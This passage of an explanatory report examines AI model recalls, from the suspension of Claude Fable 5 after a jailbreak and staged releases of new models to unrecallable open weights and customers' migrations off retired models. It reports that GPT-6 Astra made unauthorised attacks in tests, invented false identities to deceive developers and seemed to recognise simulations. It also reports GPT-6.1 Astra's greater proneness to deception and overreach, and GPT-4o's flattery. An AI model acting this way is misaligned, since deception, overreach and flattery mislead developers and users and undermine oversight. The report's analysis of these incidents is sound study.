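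The figure covers only one technique, and someone may find another. In the formula for remaining exposure, f is about 0.99 if the fault is defined as "this jailbreak works", but it could be much lower if the fault is defined as "people can jailbreak Fable 5". The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers may get answers from the weaker model more often than before.

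Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old safeguards, which had led to the order, and the new ones. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view, in an announcement that also promised the government earlier access to future models.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by Bove's count. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services worldwide on 1 July. The cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow "as quickly as possible", so some business customers had to wait longer. Anthropic was still negotiating over the remaining Glasswing partners, including those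 abroad.

Mythos 5 returned first even though it had the weaker safeguards. The government could examine a list of 100 organisations, which it could not do for the general public.

#### Effects on customers

Customers lost access to Fable 5 without warning for nearly 19 days, about six times as long as they had been able to use it. All other Claude models kept working, so most people could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had probably been using the week before. This greatly limited the damage. Like Tay and Galactica, Fable 5 went offline before many people could have built products on it.

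The suspension was harder on organisations that needed capabilities only the new models had. A hospital or bank using Mythos 5 to find security flaws in its own software had no equivalent to switch to. Foreign organisations also learned that an American order could cut off their access to a model overnight, and that they might regain it later than their American competitors. When Fable 5 was restored, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to pay for it with credits.

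Even before the suspension, Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. This gave customers less privacy, and the company acknowledged that the change hurt its relationship with them. A provider cannot easily detect misuse of a hosted model if it keeps no record of how people use it.

### Holding a model back

A model is easier to recall when fewer people have it. A provider with 50 approved customers can call each of them, ask how they use the model, and help them switch to something else. Limited release keeps recall practical while the developer looks for faults, and in September 2026 both OpenAI and Google used it for their strongest models.

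OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to test it further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety rules, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even after that, OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

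#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it announced that it would not. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model being more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

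Because no customers were using the model, OpenAI could drop the release without breaking customers' software or having to notify anyone. But the news came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the faults, so it kept most of its investment.

On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, in some cases inventing false identities to deceive developers. It often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but the institute's researchers still found them concerning. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, so they do not prove that OpenAI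 was inconsistent. But companies probably need less evidence to hold back a new model than to withdraw one that customers are paying for, which is a good reason to look for faults before release.

Jackson praises the decision but objects to OpenAI making it. A company gains a lot by having the best model on the market, and its rivals may be less careful. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough for release. The Fable 5 order shows that government decisions also cause problems when they aren't based on a public standard.

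#### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. Google also gave the US government early access. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as writing that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach".

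The first phase lasted 13 days. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Testers can discover a good deal in 13 days, especially if they know what to look for, but Fable 5 was offline for longer than that over a single jailbreak.

Google had a second reason for giving defenders access first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so that they can find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers get similar tools. Delaying wider release therefore helps even if the model has no fault. Thirteen days is still a short time for a hospital to find flaws, develop fixes and install them.

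#### What limited release can miss

A small group of specialists will mostly find the faults they are looking for. Cybersecurity experts are a sensible choice for testing whether a model helps hackers, but they might never notice that it encourages lonely people to cut off their families. OpenAI also gave its GPT-4o update a limited release, to ordinary users, but missed the model's flattery because it took their approval as a good sign.

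Withholding a model or limiting its release reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but its developer can still lose control of it during testing. OpenAI's models were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, including one the company had never released. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated the unreleased model and was working to isolate its testing environments better.

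### Where the time went

With both GPT-4o and Fable 5, delivering the correction was the quick part.

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From release to decision | About 3 days | 3 days |
| From decision to fault stopped | About 2 days, with partial relief within hours | About 7 hours at most |
| From fault stopped to model's return | The old version was already back | Nearly 19 days |

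OpenAI took longer to recognise that its model was flattering users than to reverse the change, and faster servers would have shortened the rollback by only a few hours. It could have avoided the episode by delaying the release, which had no technical barrier. Testers had noticed something odd beforehand, but the company trusted its measurements over their impressions. A test for sycophancy might have prevented the release.

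Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and therefore about whether to act at all. The industry had no shared scale for judging severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

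Such a scale would have helped in June, but it probably wouldn't have ended the argument. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on ease, because it mostly involved asking the model to fix code. People would still have to decide how to weigh the two scores. The companies drafting the scale also sell these models, so a government may not accept their judgement about when to stop selling them.

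Money mattered as well. Anthropic declined to withdraw a new flagship model, while OpenAI gave up a launch just before its own conference. OpenAI's decision is encouraging because it shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss without an order. But giving up the launch also cost less than withdrawing Anthropic's model would have, since nobody was yet paying for GPT-6.1 Astra.

In July 2026 members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to turn off, slow down or pause their models at any time, according to a news report republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI and Anthropic already had that ability in these two cases, but they lacked a reliable way to recognise the fault before release and an agreed test of when a flaw justifies a shutdown. Anthropic also lacked a way to cut off only some users.

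## Why published weights cannot be called back

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because every conversation with it ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to do this. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can later publish the weights of a closed model but cannot withdraw weights it has already published. The developer does not lose all control at once, though, and websites and cloud companies may be able to stop some uses that it cannot.

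### How a model spreads

Google's Gemma 3 is a family of open-weight models, some small enough to run on a laptop. Someone who wants the version with 27 billion weights logs in to Hugging Face, accepts Google's licence and downloads the file. Google loses control of that copy once the download finishes, because the model runs without contacting Google. Google can still learn a little from Hugging Face's download count and the account login, but neither shows what the person does with the file.

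Anyone who has downloaded the weights can upload them again under another account or on another website. The new copy, called a mirror, stays available if the original page disappears. The developer can find public mirrors by searching, but it cannot find copies on private disks.

Many people want a smaller file than the one released. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more memory than most laptops have. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces this to about 14 gigabytes. Google publishes its own compressed version of Gemma 3, and volunteers compress many other models. A compressed file no longer matches the original, so a website that searched only for exact copies would miss it.

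Next, somebody makes a derivative by training the model further for a task such as summarising contracts. Tse and colleagues warn that even training with a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards. A derivative can therefore have faults that the original developer never saw and has no reason to test for. Finally, a programmer builds the derivative into an application. The application's users may not know which model it runs on, and would not recognise its name in a recall notice.

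| Step | What the developer can still see | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A download count, and perhaps account names | Close the page to new users |
| Mirroring | Public copies that it finds by searching | Ask the website to remove them |
| Compression | Compressed copies whose uploaders name the original | Publish a corrected compressed version |
| Further training | Derivatives whose makers name the original | Publish a corrected model for them to build on |
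| Use in an application | Applications that name the model publicly | Warn the application's maker |

After the first step, every measure in the last column needs somebody else to cooperate. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models without their original safeguards, found that repackaged copies stay available under other accounts, in other formats and on other websites after the original is gone.

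### WizardLM-2

Researchers at Microsoft published the model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. In an apology the next day, which Android Authority reproduced, the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive output.

Copies had spread within a few hours. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for paying customers, had already added it to its service. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, OctoAI told readers that Microsoft had withdrawn the model and invited them to try it anyway. It also told them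 that the model was listed as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because OctoAI planned to swap in better models later. Anyone checking a list of hosted models for the name WizardLM would have missed it.

In July 2026, more than two years later, a re-uploaded copy of the largest version, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still public. Its Hugging Face page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The page also listed the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the model and describes that permission as irrevocable, so Microsoft would probably have had a weak legal case against the people who shared it.

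Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had skipped a test, and it may never have found anything seriously wrong with the model. The surviving copies could therefore do very little harm. But they would have spread just as quickly if the model had been dangerous, because people downloaded them before anyone had the test results.

### Gemma

Google's withdrawal of Gemma was much narrower. In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had made up criminal allegations against her, along with links to fake news articles. On 31 October, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that AI Studio is a tool for developers and that other people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions. Developers could still send requests to Gemma from their own software through Google's API.

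This did not satisfy Senator Marsha Blackburn. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), published by her office, quotes from her second letter to Google. She pointed out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained". She also said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that is probably the number of downloads, and the number of people would be smaller.

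Blackburn was right that removing the models from AI Studio did not affect the downloaded copies. Her own demand, that Google shut its models down until it could control them, would not have affected those copies either. Even if Google had closed AI Studio, the API and its download pages on the same day, the applications she was worried about would have kept running.

Her better point was that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question. This suggests that Google knew how to make the fault rarer, at least in a product it runs itself. Google could perhaps have done some of the same work on Gemma before publishing it.

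Gemma later returned to AI Studio in a new version. Google's release notes list two Gemma 4 models there and on the API from 2 April 2026. Around the same time, Google seems to have stopped hosting Gemma 3, in what looks like an ordinary retirement. In the Google developer forum thread *Question regarding Gemma 4 E2B and E4B endpoints*, a programmer described an email asking customers to move to Gemma 4 by 30 April. In another thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, developers reported that Gemma 3 requests had begun to fail while Gemma 4 still worked.

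In August 2026, after the hosted service had ended, Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf* page on Hugging Face still offered the compressed 27-billion-weight model to anyone who accepted the licence. Removing a model from a company's most visible website can therefore look like a recall while most ways of getting the model remain open. Google never tried to recall these files, so the episode does not show how well a serious attempt would work.

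### Counting derivatives

A developer that wanted to warn everyone with a copy would first need to know where the copies are. Researchers have begun to map the public copies and the models derived from them, using labels people add to state which model theirs came from.

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, began with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. About half named the models they used, yielding 2,975 models. The researchers then used a program to follow the declared links from each model to those it came from and to those that other people had made from it. The resulting network had 109,211 models, of which 98,436, or 90.1%, traced back to only 161. Most families were no more than two generations deep, but one reached 40.

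The method probably exaggerates the concentration. Large families have more links for the program to follow, while a model with no declared relatives and no application using it would never enter the network. Hugging Face now hosts more than two million models, so those 98,436 are less than 5% of the total. Still, a large share of the models that people use in applications probably come from a few hundred developers.

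Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as faulty. They searched for declared derivatives of these models, mentions of them in public code on GitHub, and small web applications on Hugging Face that used them. The flags were for security problems, such as files that can run hidden code when a program opens them, or hidden changes that make a model give manipulated answers to particular inputs. The flags did not cover ordinary faults in model output, such as invented facts.

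Only 136 of the flagged models, or 0.8%, had any recorded derivatives. Together they had 419, of which 182 came from three models. Flagged models appeared much more often in applications and other code. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of them in 5,040 code repositories and 657 in 1,239 web applications. Some of these uses were harmless, since the most frequently mentioned model is a dummy that Hugging Face uses for software tests. But a developer that warned only the makers of derivatives would have missed most of the recorded uses.

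The two results are compatible because most models on Hugging Face are obscure and nobody builds on them, while a few have hundreds or thousands of descendants. A faulty model picked at random will probably have none, but a fault in one of the 161 popular models could affect hundreds of others. Both studies rely on people labelling their models honestly, and neither counts private copies, so the true numbers are higher.

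### What this means for sending out a fix

The concentration makes it easier for notices to spread. Warnings from 161 developers could in principle reach the makers of nearly all the models that Ma and colleagues mapped, and Hugging Face could pass them along the declared links automatically. This does not seem to happen at the moment. Nguyen and colleagues describe a popular model for judging whether a text is positive or negative. A scanner had flagged the model for its unsafe file format, but most of its 24 derivatives had not been scanned.

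Only four of those 24 had moved to a safe format. This is weak evidence about how people respond to warnings, because some makers may never have seen one and the four may have switched for other reasons. But fixing a fault in a model's behaviour may require repeating the training, which is much harder than changing a file format.

Ordinary software gives a better idea of how often people install fixes. Ma and colleagues also checked the software libraries, or ready-made pieces of code, in their 3,859 applications. Forty-nine per cent of the applications relied on at least one library with a known security flaw, and the developers of about 70% of those applications could have reduced the danger by installing available updates. Public databases list flaws in libraries, and updating a library may mean changing only a version number. Models have no comparable database, so model fixes will probably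 spread more slowly.

A fix reaches a smaller share of models when they are built on one another in long chains. Suppose each maker waits for the model directly above to adopt the fix, and a share p of makers at each generation then adopts it. The fix reaches p^k of the models k generations down. If p is 0.5, it reaches half of the first generation, a quarter of the second and about 3% of the fifth. A maker can avoid the wait by rebuilding directly from the corrected original. Most families are shallow, so the length of the chain will often matter less than p. Developers cannot force makers to adopt a fix, but they can encourage them to switch by improving the corrected version in other ways.

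### Whether the law can reach the copies

Many users of open-weight models get them from a well-known website or run them on rented computers, and governments can give orders to the companies that provide these services. The technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy bases his argument on this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). The US government's safety review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy wants the government to include them and ban any model that fails.

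MacCarthy quotes the usual objection from Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI. Peng says published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that a ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He argues that governments still find gun and copyright laws worth having, even though some people break them. A banned model would survive where criminals trade stolen credit cards, which would make it unattractive to ordinary companies.

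The case for a ban is convincing when the fault is accidental. A hospital doesn't want a model that invents allegations about people, so it would have little reason to look for a banned copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a fault's occurrences happen on services that obey the ban, and that the ban stops 95% of those. Then 14.5% of all occurrences remain. If the fault is instead deliberate misuse, and only 40% of it happens on those services, the same ban leaves 62%.

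The size of the model also matters because fewer people can run a large one. WizardLM-2's largest version has 141 billion weights and needs about 280 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so most people would have to rent a machine to run it. Tse and colleagues think the cost of running and retraining the largest open-weight models limits their misuse mainly to people with a lot of resources. Orders to cloud companies would hinder some of these people, but they wouldn't stop the best funded, who could buy their own machines, or anyone running a small model on a laptop.

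Enforcement would also depend on recognising the model. A website can look for a banned name or file, but a model can easily appear under a different name, as OctoAI's listing shows, and compression or further training changes the file. A cloud company that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run on them. If it were required to check, it would have to inspect a great deal of private work.

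MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach companies and customers abroad. He proposes cooperation with China, where several of the strongest open-weight models come from, and argues that the United States would have more leverage if foreign developers had to pass its safety review to sell in the American market. The two countries were due to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026, and he sees some grounds for optimism in their existing cooperation against online scam centres. But China would have to agree on which models are dangerous, and its leading companies could have made some of them.

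WizardLM-2's survival is not strong evidence against MacCarthy. Microsoft deleted only its own pages, and other websites were still free to host copies. A law against hosting them would have been much harder to ignore, and would probably have prevented most of those 9,808 monthly downloads. It would also have taken the model away from researchers and businesses who chose open weights so that nobody could cut off their access.

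### Judging a model against the alternatives

Defenders of open weights can accept all of this and still argue that the marginal risk is small. If people can already do the same things with other models, being unable to recall one more may not matter much. For example, Microsoft made WizardLM-2 by further training Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral-8x22B, and Mistral published its own instruction-following version of Mixtral the same week. Anyone who couldn't get WizardLM-2 had a close substitute, so deleting every copy would probably have achieved very little.

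This reply is weaker when the alternatives are hosted models, because their providers can add a filter or cut off access, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Imagine that a developer had published an equally capable open-weight model that week, on the grounds that Fable 5 could already do everything the new model could. After the suspension, only the open model would have remained available, and suspending Fable 5 would have achieved much less. A fair comparison would include only models that people could still get if the hosted ones were withdrawn or better protected.

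The reply also doesn't help much with the first open-weight model to gain a dangerous ability, because no downloadable alternative exists yet. If another developer would soon publish a similar model anyway, a mistaken release brings the danger forward by some months. That is less bad than creating a danger that would never have existed otherwise, but it leaves defenders less time to prepare.

Comparing a model with others already available works better for abilities than for ordinary faults. A second model that can explain how to pick a lock adds little if another already gives the same explanation, but a second model that falsely says a senator committed a crime spreads the false claim further.

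### What developers can do before release

Since later fixes reach so few copies, developers of open-weight models have to put more of their effort in before publication. Tse and colleagues recommend acting on warning signs earlier than the provider of a hosted model would, because no monitoring or server-side filters will catch what the tests missed. A developer can publish a safety classifier alongside its weights, but users can leave it switched off, so lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

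Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, a method called unlearning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that, so far, other people can easily undo it. Filtering the training data looks more promising. The developer removes hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens, from the text before training, so the finished model has much less dangerous knowledge for anyone to recover.

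Casper and colleagues review the early research on filtering training data. The best results are in biology, where two groups found in 2025 that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. One of the groups, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, developed a method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

Wallace and colleagues, however, found that filtering had not worked in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of how developers filter, but developers often don't publish how much text they removed, which makes the studies hard to compare. Filtering appears to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness.

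Filtering has drawbacks even where it works. O'Brien's method also discarded many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful to biology students and doctors. The problem may be worse in computer security, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. And a developer may not learn that its filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run, when fixing the problem means starting again.

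Some people will also try to teach a filtered model what was left out of its training data. Casper and colleagues believe that enough further training can defeat any protection in the weights, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive. That would still hinder people who lack the skill or the money, and the protection extends to copies that the developer will never find. Filtering is probably the best substitute for a recall when a developer knows which knowledge is dangerous. It would have done little about Gemma's false allegations, because the model made them up and did not need to have seen them in its training data.

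### Leaked and stolen weights

A company that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. In February 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from each other, so no central server has to stay online. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the files kept circulating. Within days, Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. In 2026, Google's download page for Gemma 3 still gave instructions for using llama.cpp.

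The leak turned LLaMA's limited release into an open one without Meta choosing it. The consequences seem to have been modest, partly because LLaMA was much less capable than today's models. Meta openly published its successor, Llama 2, that July.

A leak of a leading closed model could be more dangerous than a planned open release of a similar one. A developer that expects to publish the weights can filter the training data and test how other people might modify the model. A developer that expects to keep them private may rely on safety classifiers, account checks and monitoring, which run on its servers and aren't copied with the weights. Someone who stole the weights behind Claude Fable 5, for example, would not have had to get past its safety classifiers.

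Thieves may also have good reason to keep their copy private. A government that stole a model for its own hackers would gain nothing by posting it on Hugging Face, so there would be no page to take down or users to notify. If the developer didn't discover the theft, it could keep correcting the model on its own servers and believe it had corrected every copy.

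## Products and workflows built on a model

When a provider switches off a hosted model, anything its customers have built on it stops working too. A doctor who dictates her notes may never have heard of the model that writes them up, and she discovers that she depends on it when the notes stop coming. Her software is a dependent application, meaning that it stops working, or works differently, when someone withdraws or changes the model it calls. A customer may keep using a model for months after deciding to drop it.

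### How dependence builds up

The simplest way a product depends on a model is by name. Every request to a hosted model has to name the model, so the programmer who wrote the note-taking application put something like "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022" in the code. The date at the end of the name ties the application to one version. This protects it from unexpected changes, but its requests fail once the provider shuts that version down. Fixing it may only require typing a new name, if somebody notices the failure and knows where the old name is.

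Prompts take longer to replace. The software firm has probably spent weeks adjusting its instructions to suit one model. If that model kept adding diagnoses the doctor never made, the firm may have repeated the instruction against this three times in the prompt. The same repetition might cause another model to leave out diagnoses the doctor did make.

A firm that fine-tunes a model is tied more tightly, because it has to repeat its training on the replacement and check the result.

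Tests and approvals also apply to only one version of a model. A hospital committee's approval of one model's notes, for example, does not cover its successor's. Withdrawing a model can also prevent researchers from repeating a study exactly. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ran eight open-weight models through a commercial service to see how consistently they picked out the rules in a prompt. Within ten weeks the service had withdrawn four of them, so nobody can repeat the study as Sarkar ran it. Other researchers could run the published weights elsewhere, but a different set-up might give different answers.

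Staff also have to adjust to a new model. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says she worries about the early stages of a switch. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to check. After the switch, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones, so even a replacement that is better on average could cause more errors for a while.

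### What happens when a provider retires a model

Planned retirements provide the best evidence of how customers cope. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for commits (saved code changes) whose descriptions mentioned moving off a retired model. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, so Kim could compare the date of each change with the date of the shutdown.

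The program that matched the commits made many mistakes. Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine moves away from a retired model. Many of the others only updated a list of models or some documentation. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them, so programmers seemed to migrate earlier than they did. Kim used the sample to adjust for this, which raised the share of migrations that came after shutdown from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval, 79% to 84%). The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the provider had announced it.

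A late migration does not always mean that an application broke. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations in the sample as repairs to software in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown and 14% as tidying up. Since 82% of genuine migrations were late, this suggests that about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs made after the model had gone. Some of the other programmers may have stopped using the model in time and cleaned up their code later, or had an application that nobody was using.

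Broken applications usually returned an error, but in about 8% of genuine migrations the application had failed silently because its code caught the error and kept running. One program for identifying dog breeds told every user that their dog was a golden retriever. In medical software, a silent failure could do more harm than an outage, because a doctor can work around an outage but might believe a plausible note about the wrong patient.

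The repairs were mostly small. About 94% of migrations edited the program itself, because the programmer had written the model's name directly into it, and the other 6% changed only settings or documentation. About a quarter of migrations touched three or more files. The median change added 6 lines of code for applications that only send prompts, 63 for agents, which use the model to operate other software, 155 for applications that look things up in a collection of documents, and 693 for fine-tuned applications. Kim found only 62 fine-tuned applications, however, and in the hand-checked sample the medians for these last three kinds ranged from 224 to 411 lines.

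Lines of code are a poor measure of the whole job because they leave out the time people spend checking that the new model does the work properly. Many programmers may have skipped this step, since only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned a set of tests.

Few customers left the provider that had retired their model. Among migrations that named the new model, 8% went to a different company, and another 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Customers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements. In these projects, 73% of first migrations were late, and so were 73% of later ones, although the later repairs came sooner after the shutdown.

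The study covers only public code. Private software, such as a bank's, may have staff who watch for retirement notices, or it may include forgotten scripts that nobody maintains. The search also missed anyone who changed models without naming the old one in the description. Most importantly, an abandoned application leaves no migration to count, so the study cannot show what share of all applications recovered.

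### Notice and speed

Providers differ widely in how much notice they give before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews. Kim found that longer notice went with fewer late migrations. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of its retirements, and 89% of migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and 13% of migrations were late.

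| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 13% |

In Kim's statistical model, the odds of a late migration are roughly three quarters lower when the notice period is about 2.7 times as long. But this is a correlation across a small number of retirements, and some of them don't fit the pattern. Programmers had half a year to leave the GPT-4 vision preview, for example, and nearly all of them were late.

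The Assistants API is also an unusual case, so it supports only limited conclusions. Developers had to rewrite part of their application to leave it, which Kim points out may itself encourage planning. Kim also counted late migrations early. OpenAI closed the service on 26 August 2026 and Kim's search ended in September, but in the study as a whole only 27% of late migrations came within a month of shutdown. If late migrations from this API follow the same pattern, the late share will eventually reach about 36%, which is still far below 89%.

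Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, which provided a small test of whether a shutdown date affects when programmers stop using a model. They left at about the same rate throughout, with no rush before either date. Longer notice probably helps, since nobody can prepare for a shutdown they have not heard about, but the study cannot show how much.

A provider with a dangerous model cannot wait a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 applications depend on a model with a fault that causes two serious incidents a day. If the provider switches it off at once, the incidents stop, but all 1,000 applications are unprepared. With 60 days' notice, 120 more incidents occur and, going by Anthropic's retirements, about 890 applications are still unprepared. With a year's notice, perhaps 130 to 360 are unprepared, but 730 more incidents occur.

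Judging by these figures, a couple of months' notice isn't worth giving when a model has a serious fault, because the harm continues and few customers use the time to prepare. If the correlation exaggerates the effect of notice, the case for giving it is even weaker. The main objection is that the few customers who do prepare may be the ones who matter most, such as hospitals. Kim found that popular projects were as late as obscure ones, but popularity on GitHub is a weak guide to how much harm an outage would do. A provider could address this objection by switching the model off for most customers and giving a short extension to a few whose use it can supervise.

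How quickly customers recover is what matters after a shutdown without notice. Late migrations in the study were slow, with 9% made within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months. Customers would probably migrate faster in an emergency, because it would be in the news and because a six-line change takes minutes once somebody decides to make it. Nobody has yet shut down, without notice, an old model that thousands of businesses rely on. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 came too soon after its release to test this.

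The provider can also answer requests for the withdrawn model with a safer one. Most applications would keep running, but some of the replacements in Kim's study rejected settings that the old model had accepted, so changing only the model name did not restore service. A hospital would also be using a model that its committee had never approved. An unfamiliar replacement is clearly better than an error message for a chatbot that recommends films, but stopping may be safer for software that calculates doses. Customers could tell the provider in advance which they prefer.

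### The US government's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February President Trump told most agencies to stop immediately and gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The dispute was over terms of use, not a fault in the model, but the case is still useful because few customers have more money or more authority over the people who must make the change.

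#### Civilian agencies

Some agencies stopped using Claude within days. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been writing code with it, and they moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google, according to a spokesman cited in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The Office of Personnel Management, which was only trying Claude out, stopped shortly after the announcement. Thousands of State Department staff use an internal chatbot called StateChat, which the department had designed to work with several models. The department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model whose training data ended 13 months before Claude's, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). The chatbot stayed available, but its new model had no information about the previous year's events unless someone supplied it.

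Removing Claude was more complicated for other agencies. NASA had one chatbot running on Claude and another planned, and it was not clear that either had an alternative. The health department immediately cut off staff access to Claude, then told its divisions to identify which other systems relied on it before changing anything.

That instruction was sensible because the government's own records were incomplete. FedScoop reviewed the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had published for 2025 and found mentions of Claude or Anthropic in roughly half. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs' cybersecurity centre used Claude through an Andesite AI product that ran on Amazon's cloud, so an official looking for contracts with Anthropic would have missed it.

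Some of this work soon proved unnecessary. On 26 March a federal court in California paused the president's order. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, restored Anthropic's products to its catalogue (GSA, 2026).

#### The Pentagon

The Pentagon took far longer. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks. Two weeks before the order, an official told Axios that dropping Claude would require "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). It allowed use after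 the deadline only for critical work with no viable alternative (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026).

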